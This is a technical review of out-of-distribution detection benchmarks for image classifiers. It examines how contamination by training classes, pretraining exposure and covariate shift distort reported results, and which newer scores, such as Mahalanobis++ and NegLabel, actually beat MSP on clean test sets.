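A network trained on a class has learned features that set it apart, so a classifier trained with labels for that class should pick it out almost perfectly. An ordinary detector has no such labels and should score the class as familiar. The detector should also perform poorly on a class that is new but difficult, but the classifier should be less accurate on that class than on one the network was trained on.

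He tested the rule on a ResNet-50 and a ViT, each trained once on CIFAR-10 and once on CIFAR-100.

| Setting | Number | Better detector's AUROC | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained class left in the fitting data | 20 | 0.25–0.78 | 18 |
| Same class removed from the fitting data | 20 | 0.81–1.00 | 0 |
| OOD images from another dataset | 12 | 0.64–1.00 | 1 |

The rule caught 18 of 20 leaks and passed 31 of 32 clean settings. Both missed leaks involved the CIFAR-10 class "cat", one for each network. Its features lie towards the edge of the training data, so detectors score it as somewhat unusual even when it is in the fitting data. The false alarm came from a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the new data.

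The 52 settings come from four networks, so they are not independent. Even if they were, the 95% interval for the detection rate would be 70% to 97%. Dropping the first condition would not change any decision in these settings. The classifier with labels scored at least 0.94 in all of them, leaked or clean. The condition did matter in a separate test on newsgroup posts, where posts about Mac hardware were new to the network but hard to detect. The better detector had an AUROC of 0.57, and the rule passed the class because the classifier with labels reached 0.91 rather than 0.95.

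The original memo leak is a borderline case for the rule. The check flagged it in only two of five training runs on ordinary features. The leak was much clearer in the 77 numbers from the perturbation detector, but with those numbers the check also wrongly flagged three of five classes removed from the fitting data.

Removing a class from the fitting data shows that its presence there causes the collapse. The class is still not a valid OOD class, because the network has learned to recognise it. A proper test requires retraining the network without that class. Otherwise, under the strict definition, a detector should accept images of the class, and a high AUROC means that it rejects them. Removing the class from the fitting data would not change a score like MSP, which uses no separate fitting data.

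Balachandran also applied the rule to 24 common pairs of datasets, and it flagged only the CIFAR pair that had caused the false alarm. He concludes that the usual way of combining datasets does not introduce this leak. That conclusion is reasonable, but the test images can still contain training classes. One of the unflagged pairs uses CIFAR-10 as the training data and STL-10 as the OOD data, and the two share nine of their ten classes.

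The better detector had an AUROC of about 0.8 on that pair with both networks. A detector that responded only to class could do no better than chance on the nine shared classes. If STL-10's classes are equally common, even perfect performance on the tenth would give it an AUROC of only 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. The higher result suggests that the detectors responded to differences in how the two collections look. A large covariate shift can therefore prevent the diagnostic from detecting heavy contamination. The CIFAR alarm may also be partly correct, since Balachandran himself says that CIFAR-100's classes cover CIFAR-10's broad categories.

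### Overlap and leaks

Ascarate and colleagues (2026) proposed a different check for tests in which the class treated as new overlaps with the normal classes. According to Balachandran, their index measures the share of each new-class image's nearest neighbours in feature space that come from the normal classes. A high share means the two groups are mixed together, so no detector could separate them well.

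Balachandran programmed the index himself, with 50 neighbours per image, and ran it on his 52 settings. It separated leaked from clean settings with an AUROC of 0.52, against 0.995 for his own diagnostic. The average share of normal neighbours was 8.7% in the leaked settings and 9.4% in the clean ones. He explains that a leaked class usually forms its own cluster, so most of an image's neighbours come from its own class. The index measures mixing, which doesn't show whether the cluster was in the fitting data.

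The comparison is weak evidence of which method is better in general. Twenty of the clean settings use the same network and class as the leaked ones and differ only in the fitting data. The index doesn't use the fitting data, so it should give both settings in a matched pair the same value, and a result near chance was almost guaranteed. Balachandran accepts that the index does what it was designed for and recommends using both checks, although neither detects incidental contamination.

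### Classes seen in pretraining

Seeing the test objects in pretraining could make a detector look better than it is. Many networks learn from a larger collection, such as ImageNet-21K or images from the web, before they learn the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. A fur seal is still out-of-distribution for the finished classifier, but the network may have already learned to tell fur seals from sea lions. If its features keep that distinction, a score such as Mahalanobis can use it. The test then partly measures what the network learned about fur seals in pretraining, and is a weaker measure of how it would handle an object it has never seen.

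ImageNet-OOD's images all come from ImageNet-21K. *ICONIC-444*, published in January 2026, argues that pretrained networks may have seen similar images already, "artificially inflating OOD detection performance". It raises the same concern about small collections of birds, cars and aircraft, which often require networks pretrained on ImageNet. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper does not measure it.

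Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for the effect in NINCO. They found no substantial difference between the benefit of pretraining for classes that are also in ImageNet-21K and for the others, but they advised caution because the two groups differ in size and difficulty.

Of the 64 classes, 55 overlap with ImageNet-21K and nine do not. The mean FPR of the ViT with the Mahalanobis score confirms these group sizes. It is 26.8% on the classes with overlap and 31.7% on those without, which gives the overall mean of 27.5% only if the group with overlap is the larger one: (55 × 26.8 + 9 × 31.7)/64 = 27.5.

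Seven of the tested network designs come in versions with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. The table averages the published results for these seven and shows how many percentage points lower the mean FPR is with pretraining.

| Score | 55 classes in ImageNet-21K | 9 classes not in ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 13.9 | 7.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 13.5 | 21.2 |

With MSP, pretraining helped all seven designs more on the classes it included than on the others, but with Mahalanobis it helped six of the seven less on those classes. The Mahalanobis result is the opposite of what exposure should produce, since that method works directly on the features in which the network would have stored the distinction. The exception is the ViT, the best detector in the study, whose FPR fell by 33.8 points on the classes included in pretraining and 24.9 on the others.

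With only nine classes in one group, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. For the ViT with the Mahalanobis score, the standard deviation between classes is about 29 points, so the standard error of a nine-class mean is about 10 points. The check therefore makes a very large effect of exposure unlikely, but it could miss an inflation of five or even ten points.

It also tests weaker exposure than ImageNet-OOD does, because a pretrained network has mostly seen other photographs of NINCO's classes rather than the test images themselves. A direct test would be to pretrain one network on all of ImageNet-21K and another on the same collection without the 637 test classes, then compare them on ImageNet-OOD.

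Exposure to web images is even harder to assess, because there is usually no reliable list of the images a network was trained on. But more exposure does not guarantee better detection. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested four ViTs that had been pretrained with CLIP on web images and text and then trained on ImageNet. They described the models' OOD detection as surprisingly poor despite their high accuracy.

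Whether exposure is a fault depends on the claim a paper makes. Someone choosing a network for an application can reasonably prefer one trained on many kinds of object, and its result on NINCO is useful as it stands. The result is misleading if a paper presents it as evidence that a detector recognises objects that were absent from the network's training data, or credits a new score with a gain that came from a different pretrained network.

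## Which claims of progress hold on clean images

Contamination can distort two claims about progress in OOD detection. One is that detectors wrongly accept fewer unfamiliar images than their measured error suggested. Contaminated images usually raise that error, so removing them tends to support this claim. The other is that newer scores beat MSP, the baseline from 2016. Removing contaminated images changes the errors of both MSP and the newer score, so the gap between them can grow or shrink.

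### Lower error for strong networks

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded in 2023 that many detectors work better than researchers had thought. In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detection scores on the older test sets, on cleaned samples from those sets, and on three sets built to be clean. Their most accurate network was EVA02-L, a vision transformer with 305 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The table shows the lowest FPR95 among the 21 scores for this network and for a ResNet-50.

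| Test images | EVA02-L | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven older sets, uncleaned (average) | 22.6% | 56.7% |
| Cleaned samples from those sets (pooled) | 12.2% | 51.6% |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 59.4% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 64.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 80.2% |

In the top two rows, the average counts every set equally and uses the best score for each, while the pool uses one score throughout and contains more images from the cleanest sources. This makes no difference for EVA02-L, because the equally weighted average over the eleven cleaned samples is also 12.2%. The samples are small, but their average has a margin of error of only about 1.3 points, so chance can't explain a drop of ten points. Cleaning removes almost half of this network's measured error on the older sets.

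For the ResNet-50, the difference is only about five points, and some of that probably comes from the extra weight on easy sources such as the iNaturalist plants. Most of its error remains on clean images. A weaker network misses more of the training-class objects, so its detector accepts contaminated images at a rate closer to its rate for clean ones, and removing the contaminated images changes its score less. The claim that detectors are better than they looked therefore holds mainly for strong networks.

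### Why the error on Fi-ImageNet-1k is still 65%

A clean test set can still be very hard. With EVA02-L, the best detection score accepted 65.0% of the images in Fi-ImageNet-1k, nearly four times its rate on NINCO. Rozumnyi and colleagues then extended the test to 30 networks, and the lowest FPR95 was 64.4%, from a network with 6.7 billion parameters. The test set has 655 images, so the margin of error on these rates is just under four percentage points.

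Training-class objects left in the images are unlikely to explain the detector's error, since annotators examined every image. Even if the annotators had missed such objects in 5% of the images and the detector had accepted all of those images, its error on the rest would still be about 63%.

How the images were selected explains more. Each was once in the ImageNet validation set because people had accepted it as an example of a training class. They mistook a tayra for a weasel, a concert tuba for a French horn, and a diesel locomotive for an electric one. Pictures of new objects that nobody would confuse with a training class, such as NINCO's shuttlecocks, were unlikely to be included. The set is therefore useful for measuring how detectors handle new objects that people have already mistaken for training classes, but the 65% doesn't estimate how often a detector would accept unfamiliar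 objects in general.

Close relatives of the original class make up just over half the set. The rest includes odder mistakes, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool" and a hexagonal pattern labelled "honeycomb", but these images are hard too. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight networks that classify by comparing an image with class names, using the highest class probability as the score. The average FPR95 was 83.1% on the close relatives and 75.6% on the others.

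### Newer scores and MSP in 2023

Contamination affects a comparison with MSP through both kinds of image. Let $F$ be the share of clean images that a detector accepts and $A$ the share of contaminated ones. With a contamination rate of $p$, the measured advantage of a new score over MSP is

$$(1-p)(F_{\text{MSP}} - F_{\text{new}}) + p(A_{\text{MSP}} - A_{\text{new}})$$

A real improvement can look small on a contaminated test set. Suppose 40% of the set is contaminated, and MSP accepts 50% of the clean images while the new score accepts 30%. If both accept 90% of the contaminated images, the measured advantage is 12 points, compared with 20 on the clean images alone. If MSP accepts only 75% of the contaminated images because it misses more of the training-class objects, the advantage falls to 6 points.

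On NINCO, where this problem should be negligible, the newer scores still had mixed results in 2023. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested ten of them against MSP on 26 networks. For seven of the ten, the table shows the number of networks on which the score had a lower mean FPR than MSP.

| Score | Networks on which it beat MSP (of 26) |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the class averages | 23 |
| The same, after a softmax | 23 |
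| Relative Mahalanobis | 22 |
| ViM | 17 |
| Mahalanobis | 15 |
| Energy | 11 |
| Nearest neighbours | 10 |

Only cosine similarity and relative Mahalanobis beat MSP fairly consistently. Cosine similarity compares only the direction of an image's features with that of each class average. Relative Mahalanobis takes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and subtracts the image's distance to the average of all training images.

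The best result was a mean FPR of 27.5%, from a ViT with the ordinary Mahalanobis score. MSP gave 51.9% on the same network. On a ResNet-50, MSP did better, with 72.4% against 85.9% for Mahalanobis. A paper that tested only one of these networks could therefore have reported Mahalanobis as either a large advance or a failure. The 27.5% is an average over NINCO's 64 classes, so it is not comparable with EVA02-L's 16.9%, which is calculated over all the images together.

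Gains over MSP also depended on the kind of test set. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard collection of test sets and code, compared MSP with 18 other scores on a ResNet-50. It divided the test sets into "near" sets, which are hard for existing detectors, and "far" sets, which are easier. On the far sets, 14 of the 18 scores had a higher average AUROC than MSP, by up to 10.5 points. On the near sets, only six did, and the largest gain was 2.2 points.

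Contamination can explain only a little of why the gains were small on the near sets, even though one of the two is the hard split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. Suppose a new score improves the AUROC on clean images by ten points on every test set and ranks the contaminated images as before. Using the contamination rates from the 2023 audit, the average would rise by 7.9 points on the near sets and 8.9 on the far sets. The observed gains differ by far more than that, so the finding that progress was slower on the near sets still holds.

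Covariate shift, a change in the appearance of familiar classes, is a more likely explanation for the newer scores' apparent progress. Yang and colleagues, who built ImageNet-OOD, tested detectors separately on covariate shift and on new classes. The detectors reacted more to covariate shift, and newer scores had little advantage over MSP at detecting new classes. Many of the older test sets look different from ImageNet, which favors scores that react to covariate shift. Most of the newer scores' advantage disappears on a set that looks like ImageNet.

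### A correction to the Mahalanobis score

The clearest improvement since then is a small change to an old method, the Mahalanobis score. Müller and Hein (2025) investigated in *Mahalanobis++* why the score works so well with some networks and so badly with others. The score treats each class as a cloud of points in feature space and assumes that every cloud has the same shape. If that were true, the features of different images would have roughly similar lengths, but in several networks the lengths vary much more. Images with short features then end up close to a class average whatever they show, and the detector accepts them.

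Their remedy is to divide each image's features $\phi(x)$ by their length before computing anything else:

$$\hat{\phi}(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert_2}$$

For example, the features (3, 4) have length 5, and dividing by that length gives (0.6, 0.8). The features (0.3, 0.4) give the same result, so only the direction matters. The class averages and the covariance also come from the rescaled features, and the network needs no retraining.

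The table gives the FPR95 on NINCO for five of the 44 networks they tested. The first four had ImageNet-21K pretraining.

| Network | MSP | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 48.2% | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| DeiT3-B | 61.0% | 52.5% | 38.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 38.7% | 34.6% | 18.4% |
| EVA02-L | 29.0% | 22.2% | 18.6% |
| EVA02-T | 72.7% | 65.9% | 64.0% |

Across all 44 networks, the change lowered the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score on NINCO by 10.9 points on average. It also fixed a fault found with the synthetic unit tests. The old score often classed a plain black image as in-distribution because such an image produces short feature vectors. With one SwinV2 network, the old score failed 10 of the 17 unit tests and the new one failed none.

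The correction didn't help two ViTs of the type that did best in 2023, because the lengths of their features already varied about as much as the method assumes. Results also depend heavily on the network. In the table, MSP with EVA02-L has a lower error than Mahalanobis++ with SwinV2-B, so a paper that introduces a new score and a stronger network together can easily attribute the improvement to the wrong one.

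Müller and Hein also helped to build NINCO and used it to diagnose the fault, so results from another team and another test set matter. Rozumnyi and colleagues provide both, and found that with EVA02-L, Mahalanobis++ had the lowest FPR95 of their 21 scores on NINCO and on the pooled cleaned samples.

Of the 20 scores compared with MSP on Fi-ImageNet-1k, only Mahalanobis++ and the relative Mahalanobis score with the same correction beat it on all eight networks. The average FPR95 was 78.4% for MSP, 72.1% for Mahalanobis++ and 70.3% for the corrected relative score. The nearest-neighbour score beat MSP on only one network. ASH, which removes most of a network's late activations, and DICE, which removes most of the last layer's weights, did not beat MSP on any network.

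These gains are smaller than most of those on NINCO. This may be because the images are harder, or because they come from ImageNet itself, which leaves less covariate shift that could help a score. Results on clean images now give good evidence that a newer score can beat MSP consistently, although the improvement on difficult images is modest. ImageNet-OOD adds less to the comparison because Rozumnyi and colleagues give no MSP result for it. The best score there with EVA02-L was NECO, which also uses the network's features.

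### Detectors that use a list of other things

Detectors built on networks such as CLIP can also compare an image with words for things outside the training classes, as the one in *NegRefine* does. NegLabel, the method behind most of these results, computes

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_c a(x, t_c)}{\sum_c a(x, t_c) + \sum_m a(x, u_m)}$$

where $t_c$ are the names of the training classes, $u_m$ are the other words, and $a$ grows with the similarity between the image and a word. An image that matches "tayra" better than "weasel" gets a low score, but only if "tayra" is on the list.

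Rozumnyi and colleagues compared word lists from two sources. The first list was 5,000 words from WordNet, chosen to be far from the training classes. The second was about 19,600 words from a language model, which they asked for 20 things that are easy to confuse with each training class. The table shows the average FPR95 over eight networks. The first column uses no extra words and is equivalent to MSP for these networks. The last column uses the correct names of the test objects, which no real detector would have.

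| Test set | No extra words | WordNet | Language model | Both lists | Correct names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 60.9% | 44.9% | 50.4% | 40.7% | 5.3% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 65.7% | 66.3% | 55.5% | 53.6% | 17.0% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 79.7% | 74.6% | 58.6% | 58.8% | 13.8% |

The combined list beats the baseline by at least 12 points on all three sets. These sets were built to exclude training classes, so contamination can't explain the improvement. WordNet words alone give no improvement on ImageNet-OOD, probably because words far from the training classes rarely name objects that resemble those classes. The last column suggests that the networks can usually tell new objects from familiar ones when given the right word.

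The results for Fi-ImageNet-1k are slightly optimistic because the team used that set to choose the length of both lists. The comparison with MSP also differs from the one for Mahalanobis++ because this detector has a list of likely new objects, which MSP lacks. Its success depends on whether the list covers what the system will encounter.

### Which test sets researchers use now

OpenOOD v1.5 has five OOD test sets for classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K. The near group contains NINCO and the hard split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, and the far group contains the iNaturalist plants, Textures and OpenImage-O. NINCO, the iNaturalist plants and OpenImage-O are clean or nearly clean, but the contamination rate is 41.6% for the hard split and 25.6% for the full Textures set.

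This list omits SUN and Places, which were in Huang and Li's earlier setup, and Species, which the first version of OpenOOD used. Zhang and colleagues do not give contamination as the reason. They explain only why they excluded LSUN-R and TIN-R, whose obvious image artifacts make detection trivial. They value having a near set from the same source as the training images, which the hard split provides. For CIFAR-10, they removed 1,203 overlapping images from one OOD set and 1,305 from another, but they describe no such step for the ImageNet sets.

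Zhang and colleagues grouped the ImageNet sets by how well detectors did on them, so contamination may have helped to place the Semantic Shift Benchmark among the hard ones. Contamination also makes the highest scores on the far sets difficult to interpret. A detector that separated every clean image perfectly but scored the contaminated ones just like ImageNet photographs would have an average AUROC of about 94.5% on the far sets, or 95.4% if Textures excludes the four categories that the ViM team removed. ASH reached 95.7% with a ResNet-50, probably in part by scoring some training-class pictures, such as close-ups of a zebra's stripes, lower than ImageNet photographs, which is not an improvement under the strict definition.

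Müller and Hein use the same five sets. Their headline result is an average that includes the two contaminated sets, Textures and the Semantic Shift Benchmark, but they acknowledge the problem and report NINCO separately. Their main conclusion does not depend on the contaminated sets, because Mahalanobis++ still has the lowest average error without them on all three networks for which they publish results for each set (SwinV2-B, DeiT3-B and a ConvNeXtV2-B). With SwinV2-B, its advantage over MSP is 16.9 points on NINCO but only 1.8 on the contaminated hard split. Contamination may not be the whole reason for this difference, since the two sets also contain different classes.

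Conclusions drawn from Places, which *Mysteries of the Deep* and *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* still use, are less secure. Training-class pictures make up 59.5% of that set, so a detector that correctly accepted 95% of those pictures would have an FPR95 of at least 56.5%. A detector with a lower FPR95 is rejecting more training-class pictures than it should. Any gain on Places in these two papers therefore needs to be repeated on the cleaned sample before it can count as better detection of new classes. Averages over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures need the same caution, because only the iNaturalist plants are nearly clean.

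Other recent papers handle contamination more carefully. COSTARR and *NegRefine* leave the heavily contaminated sets out of their main results. Rozumnyi and colleagues report EVA02-L's results on the older sets both before and after cleaning, but they don't do this for their word lists. They average the word-list results over NINCO, ImageNet-OOD and the eleven uncleaned older sets, and the combined list beats the WordNet list by only 0.4 points on that average. Its advantage is 4.2 points on NINCO and 12.7 on ImageNet-OOD, so the case for adding the language model's words is stronger on these clean sets than on the average.
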